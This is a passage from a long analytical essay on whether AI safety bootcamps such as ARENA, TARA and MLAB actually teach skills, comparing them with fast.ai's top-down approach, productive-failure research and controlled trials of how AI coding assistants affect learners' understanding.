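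The ratings also can't show which group was stronger. The January 2026 participants rated themselves higher than earlier groups in reinforcement learning and evaluations, both before and after the bootcamp, and ARENA took this as a sign of a particularly capable group. The next group started lower, although it came from the largest pool of applicants so far and included more people with doctoral training. ARENA did not conclude that this group was weaker, and suggested instead that academics from outside AI safety were more aware of how much they had to learn. That may well be right, but then the January group's higher ratings could reflect confidence rather than ability.

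The comparison between subjects is more reliable than the estimates themselves. In all five rounds, participants estimated that learning evaluations on their own would take them 1.3 to 1.6 weeks, and reinforcement learning 2.7 to 3.3 weeks. People who enjoyed a course may exaggerate how long they would have needed without it, but they would probably do so for every subject, and the gap would remain.

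The estimate for transformers and interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks in January to 2.4 in the summer, although ARENA had added new material in between. Better AI tutors might be part of the reason, but the estimate for reinforcement learning rose over the same months, so the drop could also be chance.

### ARBOx, TARA and MLAB

There is less data from other bootcamps. Lester, the president of the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, gave some results from ARBOx in the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. Participants' average agreement that it had helped them develop technical skills in machine learning for AI safety was 9.15 out of 10. Of the 19 people who answered a survey on the second run, 14 were happy with its length, five wanted it longer and none wanted it shorter. Lester thought that much of its value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction. If so, a two-week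 course might do nearly as much for someone's career as a five-week one, because confidence probably doesn't keep growing in proportion to the time spent.

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, taught most of ARENA's curriculum part-time in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met for a full day every Saturday for 14 weeks, worked in pairs with support from a remote teaching assistant, and studied for about three and a half hours during the week. The organisers left out reinforcement learning for lack of time, though several participants asked for it. They chose 21 people from 46 applicants without interviews, and 19 finished. Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, which the organisers returned with a small bonus on completion. Free venues and volunteer staff helped keep the programme's cost to about 900 Australian dollars per person.

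TARA's most useful finding is that its 19 finishers put their average chance of getting through the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8 per cent, with nine putting it at 30 per cent or lower. ARENA's estimate of 9.6 weeks for studying alone therefore needs qualifying, because many people who started alone would probably stop. One ARENA 8.0 participant similarly valued the course less for its speed than for "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

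TARA used largely the same exercises as ARENA, so comparing the two could have shown how much of ARENA's effect depends on five full-time weeks in a shared office. But instead of using ARENA's before-and-after ratings, TARA's organisers asked participants each week whether they could explain the material to a newcomer. Most were moderately to very confident that they could.

Redwood Research reported that participants rated the first MLAB highly. Its hiring decisions are much better evidence than the survey because it had watched participants write code for weeks. Redwood employed three of the 28 participants and made an offer to a fourth, who took a different job. About two-thirds of the group were students who couldn't start work immediately, so Redwood was choosing from perhaps nine or ten people. However, the people it hired may already have had the necessary skills before MLAB.

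### Jobs after the course

At the end of ARENA 8.0, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA. ARENA called the outcomes "an exceptional return", but on the last day it could attribute only those two hiring processes to the course.

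Earlier rounds look similar. Eight people finished ARENA 5.0 with confirmed offers, but they already held most of these when they arrived. After ARENA 6.0, one participant credited the course with a part-time safety role, and at least two were in recruitment processes that began because of it. Of the 19 people who finished TARA, one accepted a place on a research programme and three got part-time safety jobs based on their course projects.

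A count of hires on the last day of a bootcamp probably understates its effect, because hiring takes months. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants after about six months to ask whether the course had helped them get their jobs and whether they used the skills. They already knew that OpenAI had hired one participant to work on evaluations.

The skills also transfer to jobs that have nothing to do with safety. One reader of the ARENA organisers' account remarked that they seemed to have trained future capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more powerful. An organiser replied that ARENA chose people who already cared about alignment, and that all five full-time participants in the first run had gone on to work that excited the organisers. But someone from the second run wrote that they might well work on capabilities the following year. They preferred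 alignment but had gone months with little or no funding.

Some people learn that the work doesn't suit them. Of the 19 TARA participants, 15 finished more motivated to pursue a safety career, but one finished less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was difficult. It is better to find this out after 14 Saturdays than after leaving a job, even if the exercises teach nothing lasting.

### Reasons to doubt the ratings

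ARENA has no control group. Its participants are ambitious people who had set aside five weeks for machine learning, and many would have learned something in that time anyway. Their estimate of 9.6 weeks is a guess about a course of study they never tried.

The surveys also don't measure performance. Participants who rate themselves 10 out of 10 at building a transformer may be sincere, but they built theirs with ARENA's instructions and tests, and perhaps a teaching assistant's help. The surveys can't show whether they would notice a missing causal mask in a program without tests.

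People also change their standards as they learn. Suppose someone rates their interpretability skill at 5 on the first day and 7 on the last, but after meeting strong researchers, they think they really started at 3. Their survey answers would show a gain of 2, although by their new standard they gained 4. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 described this problem, so in the next round ARENA asked people on the last day how accurate their first ratings had been. This was meant to account for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated, underestimated and accurately judged their skills.

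In ARENA 8.0, most participants thought their first ratings of their own skills had been about right. A significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and only two said they had overestimated. Correcting for this would make the average gain smaller, because someone who started at 4 and wrote down 3 has improved by one point less than the survey shows. ARENA didn't ask how large the errors were. It could ask participants on the last day to rate their first-day skills again, though someone who enjoyed the course might rate their earlier skills too low.

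Participants gave their final ratings on a day when they were finishing projects and saying goodbye, two weeks after the reinforcement learning material and three weeks after transformers. That is long enough to forget some details, but the ratings are weak evidence of what participants could do six months later. The surveys also leave out people who quit, which was only one person in ARENA 8.0 but two of TARA's original 21. The organisers of MLSS, a machine learning safety course that paid its students, acknowledged that their exit survey was biased towards graduates, who had to fill it in to receive their last payment.

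Even if the gains are real, the exercises may not be the main cause. Participants also had lectures, a programming partner, teaching assistants, visiting researchers, and meals in an office full of people doing safety work. In ARENA 8.0, they rated the value of working in that office at 9.4 out of 10, the teaching at 8.7 and their enjoyment of the exercises at 8.1. These were different questions, so the order is only suggestive. When ARENA asked these participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 mentioned machine learning skills or knowledge. In ARENA 6.0, 11 of the 26 who answered did, while 14 mentioned personal connections and 13 mentioned confidence.

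This matters most to people learning alone. They can download the same notebooks, but most of the other things ARENA's participants credit for their progress are available only in London.

### Do the programmes train people or pick them?

According to the sprint proposal, ARENA benefited the field most as a signal to other programmes. Many participants had done safety research before they came. At least four people went on to competitive fellowships after only two weeks of teaching at ARBOx: one at Anthropic, two at LASR Labs and one at MATS.

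JamesH was unconvinced, arguing that ARBOx's alumni might have done well because a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. The author then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word, but said those four people had a very good chance of winning their fellowships anyway, because ARBOx, ARENA and the fellowships all look for similar people.

A bootcamp that only selects people who would have succeeded anyway adds nothing to their careers, but one that certifies them can help by showing employers whom to trust, even if participants learn little. Since 2025, ARENA has given people who complete the programme a certificate for their LinkedIn profiles. Sturb listed the validation of being accepted among the most valuable things ARENA had provided.

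Selection must explain some of the success. ARENA 8.0 offered places to fewer than one in 16 applicants, after a coding test and interviews, and people chosen that carefully would do well after almost any five-week course. But selection and certification don't easily explain why people with jobs enrol. Most participants who had job offers at the end of ARENA 5.0 already had them at the start, and ARENA said they came largely because the content would help them do the work. One commenter made a similar argument about people who take ARENA after MATS, saying that the second credential adds nothing to the first. The author replied that it might even look bad, which would give those people still less reason to come for the credential. These cases show that participants expect to learn something, but not whether they do.

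ARENA has analysed its own records, and JamesH said that among applicants on the margin of being accepted, attending affected what they went on to do. If the people just above and just below the line were equally able, that is evidence against the idea that ARENA only selects people who would have succeeded anyway. But ARENA hasn't published the analysis, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect, the number of people, or how it defined the margin. JamesH also pointed out that the effect could come from the value of the signal, since an employer who trusts ARENA's name would favour those who attended even if they had learned nothing.

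Career records can't separate training from certification, since both predict better jobs. A skills test that employers never see could.

| Result among equally able applicants | If ARENA trains | If ARENA only selects | If ARENA only certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who attended get better jobs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Those who attended do better on a skills test months later | Yes | No | No |

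### A study that could settle it

ARENA could fill about half of its places in the usual way and the rest by lottery. If it had 12 places left and 24 applicants it could hardly tell apart, 12 would attend, and the other 12 would get the free online materials and a fee for taking the same tests. A lottery would avoid the main weakness of comparing people on either side of a cut-off, that those above it may be slightly better.

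Everyone would take the test before the course, on the last day and six months later. It would last perhaps three hours, without AI assistants or supplied answers. In the first part, participants would write causal attention in an empty file using PyTorch's tensors and show that it works. In the second, they would debug programs that run without errors but contain planted mistakes, such as a GPT that masks after the softmax, a training loop that never resets its gradients, or a PPO program with min where it needs max. In the third, they would look for errors in evaluation transcripts where a broken tool has spoiled some of the runs. If attendance improved scores on the first two parts but not the third, the course would have taught people to build and repair networks without making them better at finding silent errors elsewhere. Graders wouldn't know who had attended.

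One round, with 12 people in each group, would have a good chance of detecting only a difference of at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which means the average participant outscoring about 87 per cent of the comparison group. Three rounds, about a year of ARENA, would lower that threshold to roughly 0.7 standard deviations, or 75 per cent. The results would apply only to borderline applicants, and the strongest ones might gain more or less.

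Programmes can get people to answer six months later. MATS surveyed and interviewed people about five months after its spring 2024 extension programme, and Lester said that ARBOx was running a six-month follow-up.

A lottery would show whether ARENA works, but not whether writing components from scratch is the reason. To test that, ARENA would have to have half the people it admits write their own transformer and PPO, while the other half ran experiments on library versions for the same hours, with the same teachers and in the same office. Both groups would then take the same test. The evaluation transcripts would be its fairest part, since neither group would have practised for them.

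ARENA could start more simply, by giving the test to its own participants on the first and last days. This would still lack a control group, but it would show whether people who rate themselves 9 at building a transformer can find the mistake in a broken one. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed measuring learning by more than self-reports, by judging final projects on depth of understanding, originality, clarity and code quality. Three years later, ARENA's published evidence still consists mainly of self-reports.

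## Is it better to start from the parts or from a working whole?

Bootcamps such as ARENA have people write a network's parts before they do much with a finished model. The online school fast.ai reverses this order. Its students train a working model in the first lesson and cover most of the parts in a second course. The courses are free and hundreds of thousands of people have taken them, so fast.ai is the obvious alternative for someone who can't spend five weeks at ARENA in London.

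### fast.ai's order

Jeremy Howard (2024) recalls in *A New Chapter for fast.ai* that he and Rachel Thomas launched fast.ai in 2016 to democratise AI. *About this course*, the page for the 2018 edition, describes the teaching as "top down". Students use deep learning on their own problems in week one and don't begin to learn why it works until week two.

The 2022 edition, *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022* (Howard, 2022), follows the same plan. In the first five minutes, students watch the whole process of training and using a model that would have been at the edge of research in 2015. By the end of the second lesson, they have collected their own data, trained a model on it and put the model on the web. They can do this so early because they start from a model somebody else has trained and train it a little further on their own pictures. Gradient descent and matrix products come in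 lesson three. In lesson five, students write a small network and its training loop in Python and PyTorch.

Howard once taught recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, by taking one apart. He began with three lines of code that called a library, then replaced the library with layers written in a lower-level framework, and finally replaced the framework with plain Python. Bootcamp participants go through much the same steps in reverse.

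Where students start affects which mistakes they get to practise on. A student who calls a library's attention layer can't forget the causal mask, but can easily make mistakes with the data. Suppose a student collects 1,000 photographs from the web and holds back 200 for testing, but 30 of those are copies of photographs in the training set. The model gets all 30 right and 136 of the other 170, so it scores 83 per cent, although its accuracy on new photographs is 80 per cent. This error is also silent, and it is more like the faults evaluators look for than a scrambled attention head is.

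fast.ai's evidence that its order works consists of success stories. Howard describes Isaac Dimitrovsky, who had played with machine learning for a couple of years without really understanding it. The course made it click, and he went on to win an international competition to score joint damage in arthritis patients' X-rays. It's an impressive story, but his two years of confusion may have prepared him for the course. Howard gives the number of students and video views, and no figure for how many people finish.

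### Playing the whole game

fast.ai's founders took much of their approach from David Perkins, in *Making Learning Whole* (2009). Perkins, an education professor at Harvard, was a mediocre baseball player as a child but thinks he learned the game in a good way. He and his friends played in backyards with one or two bases and seven or eight children. From the start he knew what a hit was for and how a team scored. He calls this a "junior version" of the game, and complains that schools rarely offer one. Pupils instead practise pieces of mathematics or writing for years, with a promise that the pieces will fit together later. His name for this is "elementitis".

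He worries about pupils who can calculate but can't choose what to calculate. He told Hough (2009), in *Let the Games Begin*, that many children who have practised arithmetic can't tell whether a problem calls for adding or multiplying. He explained that teachers keep teaching this way because mistakes in the pieces are the easiest to see. The same applies to programming notebooks. A test can check within a second that an attention function returns the right numbers, but not whether attention was worth looking at.

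Perkins thinks learning a few elements first is a good short-term strategy, as long as the learner soon puts them together. He also insists on practicing the hard parts separately. His parents played bridge with the same couple for many years without getting any better, because playing the whole game doesn't by itself fix a weakness.

By this standard, the bootcamps have a mild case of elementitis at worst. MLAB's participants loaded the published parameters into a ResNet they had written and had a working image classifier within days. It is harder to say what counts as the whole game. Writing GPT-2 and sampling text from it is a fair junior version if the game is building language models. If the game is safety research, it also includes choosing a question, designing an experiment and deciding whether to believe the result, and ARENA leaves most of that to its final week. The proposal to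 replace ARENA's exercises with one-week sprints is close to Perkins's argument, though its author didn't put it that way.

fast.ai's first lesson doesn't play that game either, since classifying photographs isn't safety research. A junior version of interpretability might be the landmark experiment on GPT-2 small, which a beginner with a library and a prepared notebook could probably run in an afternoon. The results would raise questions that the beginner could answer by building the layers.

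### The second course rebuilds the library

fast.ai does not stop at the working model. Its second course goes down to arithmetic and builds up again, and Howard jokes that it should be called impractical deep learning. In *Lesson 8 (2019)*, the opening lecture of that year's edition, he set out the rules as a game. Students could use plain Python and its standard library, a plotting library and a tool for downloading data. From PyTorch they could take only arrays, random numbers and indexing. Once they had rebuilt a piece of PyTorch or of fast.ai's own library, they could use the official version from then on.

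The first piece was matrix multiplication. Each number in the result comes from multiplying the matching entries of a row and a column and adding the products, so the plain version has three nested loops, and multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices takes a million multiplications. Students then replace the innermost loop with a single operation on a whole row, and remove another loop by having the software repeat a small array to match a larger one. After that they may use PyTorch's version. Karpathy's advice to write a slow program and remove one loop at a time leads to the same exercise.

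The 2022–23 edition is stricter about what students may use. The course's *Part 2 overview* defines "from scratch" as using only Python and its standard library, and Howard (2023), in *From Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion*, says that students use PyTorch only after writing everything they need in pure Python. They build a small framework, miniai, and end with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The course therefore starts at a lower level than ARENA's backpropagation exercise, which uses NumPy's arrays.

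Howard's reasons for the second course are much like those a bootcamp would give. He argued in 2019 that people who have built everything themselves can see that most new papers are small variations on things they know, and can debug and change any part. He also said that if you can create something from scratch, you know you understand it. That goes too far, since people can reproduce GPT-2 exactly without knowing why its designers moved a LayerNorm. He was more careful about who needs this knowledge, telling students in *Lesson 9* (October 2022) that they wouldn't need the details to use these models, but that the details would be very helpful to future researchers and to people with complicated custom products. Interpretability researchers clearly belong in that group, so fast.ai and ARENA largely agree that they should write a transformer but disagree about when.

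Both schools also favor small steps. fast.ai's latest course teaches people to write a few lines at a time and check the output before going on. *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue* (Whitaker, 2025) gives the example of extracting a sorted list from two columns of numbers. The programmer splits the text into lines, takes the first number from each line, and sorts the numbers, checking the output after each step, and only then combines the steps into a function. Shlegeris wanted small exercises at MLAB for the same fast feedback. Whitaker's evidence is the enthusiasm of about 1,000 trial users, and his company sells the course.

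### After 10, 40 and 100 hours

The table below is a rough comparison based on the published syllabuses. Howard expects about 10 hours of work per video. His first course has eight lessons, and the second starts at lesson nine. For the bootcamps, the table uses MLAB's eight-hour day, the first days of the Oxford plan and the order of weeks at ARENA 8.0.

| Hours | fast.ai | Bootcamp |
|---|---|---|
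| 10 | Has trained a first model using the library | Has written a renderer and started on ResNet's layers |
| 40 | Has put a model trained on their own data on the web, met gradient descent, and used a pretrained language model to compare phrases from patents | Has finished the fundamentals, including backpropagation code |
| 100 | Has written a small network, its training loop and a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees), finished the first course and started the second | Has built a GPT-2-style transformer, experimented on its internals and started on reinforcement learning |

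If the goal is safety research, the bootcamp looks far ahead after 100 hours. But its participants passed a coding test to get in and had in-person teachers, while Howard's estimate is for people learning at home from a video. ARENA participants' guesses about how long they would take alone come to roughly 100 hours for the fundamentals and 200 to reach the end of the transformer material, assuming 40 hours a week. Someone working through ARENA's notebooks alone might therefore not have built a transformer after 100 hours.

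fast.ai's full path seems to take about as long. An older edition of the second course had around 20 hours of lessons and asked for 10 hours a week over seven weeks, according to Class Central's *Cutting Edge Deep Learning For Coders*. The current one has more than 30 hours of video, which at the same ratio comes to at least 105 hours. Added to 80 for the first course, that makes 185 or more. These are crude estimates, and the end points differ, since fast.ai finishes with image generation (transformers included) and ARENA goes into interpretability and reinforcement learning.

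The order matters most for people who quit, and many do. People who finished TARA estimated that they had a less than 50% chance of getting through ARENA's curriculum alone. Someone who quits fast.ai after 40 hours has a model on the web and knows how to train another, while someone who quits the bootcamp material at the same point may understand gradients well but has nothing of their own that works. Someone who was always going to finish and wants to do interpretability can skip fast.ai's patent exercise.

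### Explain first, or let people try first?

Education researchers have run controlled studies of teaching order, but they usually compare explaining first with practising first, rather than starting from parts with starting from a whole. The participants were mostly school pupils and undergraduates studying mathematics and science, and none of the studies cited here involved safety researchers.

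Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) make a well-known case for explaining first. They argue that when beginners must find a method for themselves, trial and error fills their working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once) and leaves little room for learning the method. They recommend that teachers instead show worked examples, which are problems with every step of the solution written out.

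A worked example for backpropagation might be a table of gradients for (w × x + b − y)², listed from the loss back to w. After reading it, the student gets the same formula with w = 3, b = 0, x = 2 and y = 4. The teacher supplies the prediction of 6 and its gradient of 4, so the student only has to multiply by x to get the gradient of 8 for w. In the next problem, the student works out every step.

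Removing the help is essential because guidance that helps beginners becomes less useful as they improve and can eventually hold them back. Psychologists call this the expertise-reversal effect. Someone who already knows the chain rule could solve a problem faster than they could read its solution, and reading it means reconciling the teacher's steps with their own. ARENA's choice to make its opening week optional fits this finding, but giving the same function outlines and hints to a beginner and to someone who has already built two transformers conflicts with it.

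Kapur argues for the reverse order, in which students attempt a problem before anyone explains the concept. He calls it productive failure, because the students nearly always fail. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, describe a 2012 study of 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore. One group spent 40 minutes with a table of goals scored by three footballers over 20 years, trying to invent a formula for which player was most consistent. The designers gave all three players the same average (14 goals a season) and the same range (9 to 19), so the obvious answers would not work. The players differ in standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical season falls from the average, with values of about 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 goals.

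No group in the class found the standard deviation, though the groups averaged six ideas each. The teacher then compared their ideas and explained the standard method. In the other condition, students got the explanation and worked examples first, then tried the footballer problem. Both conditions had the same teacher and the same number of lessons. On a test the next day, students in the two conditions were about equally good at calculating a standard deviation, but those who had tried the problem first did better on questions about why the formula works and on a related topic they hadn't been taught. Kapur assigned whole classes to the conditions instead of individuals, so differences between the classes could account for part of the result.

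In 2021, Sinha and Kapur pooled 166 comparisons, with more than 12,000 participants, between students who tried a problem first and students who had the explanation first. Trying the problem first raised scores on understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), enough for the average student who tried first to outscore about 64 per cent of those who had the explanation first. Where lessons followed Kapur's design closely, the effect reached 0.58, or about 72 per cent. Trying first did not improve routine skill. More than a third of the comparisons involved undergraduates, and about half took place in real classes without full random assignment, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Instruction Then Problem-Solving, or Vice Versa?*.

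The 0.36 deserves some caution. Kapur invented the method, and he and Sinha looked for studies among articles that cite his main papers, which probably over-represents people who like it. *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction*, an ETH Zurich record of this line of work, also acknowledges that the lessons they pooled varied enormously. A figure from an ETH Zurich course is weaker still. About 60 per cent of students did optional problems before five key lectures each semester, and *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) puts their pass rate 20 per cent above the usual 55 per cent, but students who volunteer for extra problems would presumably have done well anyway.

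The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kapur and Roll say that the early struggle works only when explicit teaching follows, so neither side supports giving a beginner an empty file and no teaching.

| Finding | Who it applies to | What the lesson needs |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples help | Beginners in the topic | Complete solutions, then practice with less and less help |
| Guidance stops helping | People who can already solve such problems | Some way to notice this and remove the help |
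| Trying first helps understanding | Mainly secondary-school age and older, in science and mathematics | A problem with many partial answers that learners can judge for themselves, then teaching that builds on their attempts |

### Which of these is a coding exercise?

The usual from-scratch exercise doesn't meet the conditions for productive failure, so research on productive failure doesn't support the common defense that the struggle is what teaches. A typical notebook explains attention before students write the code, and there is one right answer. That is close to what Kirschner's side recommends, and it may well be a good way to learn. But students struggle mostly with tensor shapes and syntax, whereas Kapur and Roll want the calculation to be light so that students can think about ideas.

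fast.ai's first lesson doesn't fit either. Running a notebook that works isn't failing at a problem, and it leaves the learner with no wrong ideas for a teacher to build on. The 2022 course comes nearer when it has students build decision trees and simple classifiers by hand in an interactive tool.

A productive-failure version of the attention lesson would begin before the teacher introduces queries and keys. The teacher might ask how a model given "The keys to the cabinet" could predict that the next word should be "are" and not "is". One learner suggests using the nearest word, "cabinet", which gives "is". Another suggests averaging all the earlier words equally, which mixes a plural noun with a singular one. A third suggests giving more weight to words that resemble the current one, but this again favors "cabinet", because the current word resembles itself most. Once learners have seen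 why each idea fails, the teacher can show why attention uses one vector to search for relevant words (the query) and another to describe what each word contains (the key).

This would take perhaps half an hour and no code. Kapur and Roll suggest saving the method for three to five big ideas in a semester, so a bootcamp might use it for attention, adding up gradients when a value is used twice, and PPO's clipping. Giving hints during the attempt probably wouldn't change much. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), which covered 118 comparisons of different kinds of preparation from 33 articles, found no significant difference between problems with and without such support (−0.08 standard deviations, interval −0.20 to 0.04).

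Hobbhahn's rules for building a transformer at home used a little of both approaches, since he could study explanations first but had to try writing the code before looking at anyone else's. Someone studying alone can easily copy that sequence, but it's much harder for them to get a teacher's explanation of what was wrong with their idea.

### Near and far transfer

Whether a course starts from parts or wholes, its graduates will work on problems that weren't in it. Near transfer is applying what was learned to a task that closely resembles the practised one, and far transfer is applying it to a task that shares only something general, such as the need for careful reasoning. Near transfer is common, but far transfer is much rarer than teachers hope, and people often fail to use a method they know until somebody points out that it applies. Perkins recalls a science teacher complaining that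 students forgot their mathematics while crossing the hall from the mathematics room.

The productive-failure studies show the same limit. In Singapore, students had to adapt the standard deviation to another topic in statistics, which is fairly near transfer. Kapur and Roll report that trying problems first has been less effective for general skills that aren't tied to a subject.

Writing GPT-2 should therefore help most with tasks that involve similar models. Many newer language models, for example, let several attention heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. If GPT-2 small's 12 heads shared them in groups of three, the key matrix would produce 256 numbers per token instead of 768, and the code would use each set of 64 for three heads. Someone who has written the original attention layer can probably make that change in minutes and will know which shapes to check. They can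 also read unfamiliar transformer code and choose sensible places to overwrite activations.

PPO is further away. It uses the same languages, tools and habit of checking small pieces, but knowing about causal masks doesn't help with an episode that ends at its time limit and looks like a failure. Reading evaluation transcripts is further still, and choosing a research question is about the furthest.

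Perkins's remedy for poor transfer is to practise in unfamiliar settings. A bootcamp could give people a broken evaluation in the same week as a broken transformer and ask what the two faults have in common. In both cases, a program ran to the end and printed a believable number despite the fault. People are more likely to remember this connection if a teacher points it out, and the exercise takes about an hour.

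### The comparison that nobody has run

There appears to be no controlled comparison from 2024 to 2026 of machine-learning courses that start from scratch with courses that start from a library. For either kind of course, the general research supports explaining things to beginners, withdrawing help as they improve, and letting people attempt a few central ideas before explaining them. It provides little evidence on whether to build a transformer before or after using one. The lessons in these studies typically taught a single concept, whereas a bootcamp runs for weeks and its participants are adults who chose to be there.

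In *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education*, Skycak suggests planning the overall route top-down and carrying out the individual steps bottom-up. This is only his opinion, but it seems sensible in the absence of direct evidence. A future interpretability researcher would start from an experiment they want to run, see that it requires understanding the residual stream, and then build a transformer in small, well-explained steps. A future evaluator planning the same way might never need to learn backpropagation.

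A proper test would teach two groups the same material in opposite orders. One group would experiment on GPT-2 through a library for a week and then spend a week building it, and the other would build it first. If the order mattered as much as it did in Sinha and Kapur's studies (0.36 standard deviations), the test would need about 120 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. ARENA would need roughly three years to enroll that many people. fast.ai had 1,000 people in the trial of its problem-solving course, so it could have run the test with one intake.

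## What happens to learning when an AI assistant writes the code?

Course exercises assume that the learner writes the code, but an AI assistant can now write a backpropagation engine or an attention layer on request, and a learner who is stuck has an obvious reason to ask for one. Several research groups have run experiments on what people learn when they use AI assistants. They studied programmers, university students and school pupils working on subjects that included a Python library, introductory C, competitive programming, mathematics, law and essay topics. The researchers didn't teach neural networks or recruit safety researchers, so their results apply to bootcamps only by analogy.

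### A trial with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a bootcamp exercise. The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance programmers, used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server.

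All participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs: a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They all got starter code, a short explanation of the ideas and access to web search, so the set-up resembled a course notebook. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of them a chat assistant as well. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see the participant's code, and would write a complete correct answer if asked.

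Then everyone took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered seven ideas from the tasks. Participants had to find bugs, read code and answer questions about concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because people can easily fix syntax mistakes by searching or asking an assistant.

People who had used the assistant scored lower. Anthropic's summary of the trial gives averages of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010), so the average person who worked without the assistant outscored about 77 per cent of those who had it. The gap in points is slightly uncertain, because the paper also reports it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17.

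The group with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Everyone in that group completed both tasks. Four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, but the unassisted group still learned more about Trio.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assisted group was much faster, largely because the others struggled with ordinary Python, such as how to format a string. Shen and Tamkin added hints about that syntax before the main trial, and most of the time saving disappeared. The quiz gap appeared in both the pilot and the main trial.

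### Learning from error messages

The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the unassisted group had more errors to fix. The median participant hit three errors in the unassisted group and one in the assisted group. Ten of the 12 people who finished both tasks without errors had the assistant.

Fixing some of these errors required understanding the same concepts the quiz tested. In Trio, a programmer writes "await" before an operation that may have to wait. If they leave it out before a one-second pause, the program carries on without pausing, and Python prints a warning that the operation was never awaited. To fix this, they have to understand that calling such a function only prepares the work and that "await" makes it happen. People who pasted in correct code never saw the warning.

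This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't isolate it. Shen and Tamkin randomised access to the assistant, not the number of errors. They registered the main comparison in advance, but not the breakdown of quiz scores by question type, which was exploratory. Shen did the work as an Anthropic fellow and Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result goes against the commercial interests of the company that supported the work.

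Many errors in neural networks are silent, so a learner gets no warning unless a course test catches them. If Shen and Tamkin are right about errors, the benefit of writing attention by hand depends partly on having a test that fails and on learners working out why themselves.

### Six patterns of use

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the assisted group by how they had used the assistant.

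| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Got code from the assistant, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual questions | 7 | Asked only about ideas, wrote the code and fixed the errors themselves | 22 min | 65% |
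| Delegation | 4 | Had the assistant write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | 4 | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated debugging | 4 | Had the assistant find and fix problems again and again | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the three higher-scoring patterns averaged about 69 per cent, and the twelve in the lower three averaged about 33. So the people who used the assistant well scored about the same as those without one, and took about as long. Even on the most favourable reading, the assistant didn't help anyone much in this trial, except the two people who scored 86 per cent.

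Nobody assigned people to these patterns, and the groups are tiny. Someone who asks how Trio handles concurrent tasks may be a stronger programmer, or simply more curious, than someone who asks for the finished function. The problem is clearest in the repeated-debugging group, which was the slowest and had the lowest scores. People who are already confused ask for help with bugs more often, so the confusion may have come first. Anthropic also warns that the patterns don't establish cause.

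The comparison between delegation and generation followed by comprehension is still interesting because both groups let the assistant write the code, but the two people in the second group then asked follow-up questions. If a larger trial confirmed the result, it would mean that the learner's own effort to understand the code matters more than who wrote it.

The recordings also showed that some participants pasted the assistant's code and others retyped it by hand. Those who retyped it took about as long as people with no assistant, but scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted. In this trial, typing by itself added time without measurably improving understanding, which is relevant to some learners' advice to type out a reference implementation line by line.

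Participants had some idea of what they had missed. The unassisted group rated their learning higher, and some people in the assisted group wrote that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to the library. This is mildly reassuring about self-ratings, which here correctly showed which group had learned more. But in the first pilot, 35 per cent of people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so after stricter warnings, so Shen and Tamkin had to switch to a platform that recorded screens.

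### Better marks and weaker recall

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, ran a similar trial with beginners. They analysed results from 55 computer science undergraduates in Sydney, most with a year or less of C experience. The students had 30 minutes to fill in missing functions in three short C programs. One group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off.

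The students with ChatGPT got much better marks but remembered less about what they had done. Afterwards, all the students answered ten open questions from memory, with no access to their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

| Measure | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the three programs | 89% | 69% |
| Time on the three programs | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |
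| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The gap between the two groups was already there when the students left the room, and it stayed about the same over the next two days because both groups forgot at a similar rate.

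The ChatGPT group's higher marks were not good evidence that they knew more C. Several of those who lost marks had simply not pasted the full instructions into ChatGPT. A bootcamp that judged participants by finished notebooks would have the same problem, because someone who didn't understand attention could pass every test by pasting the right cell.

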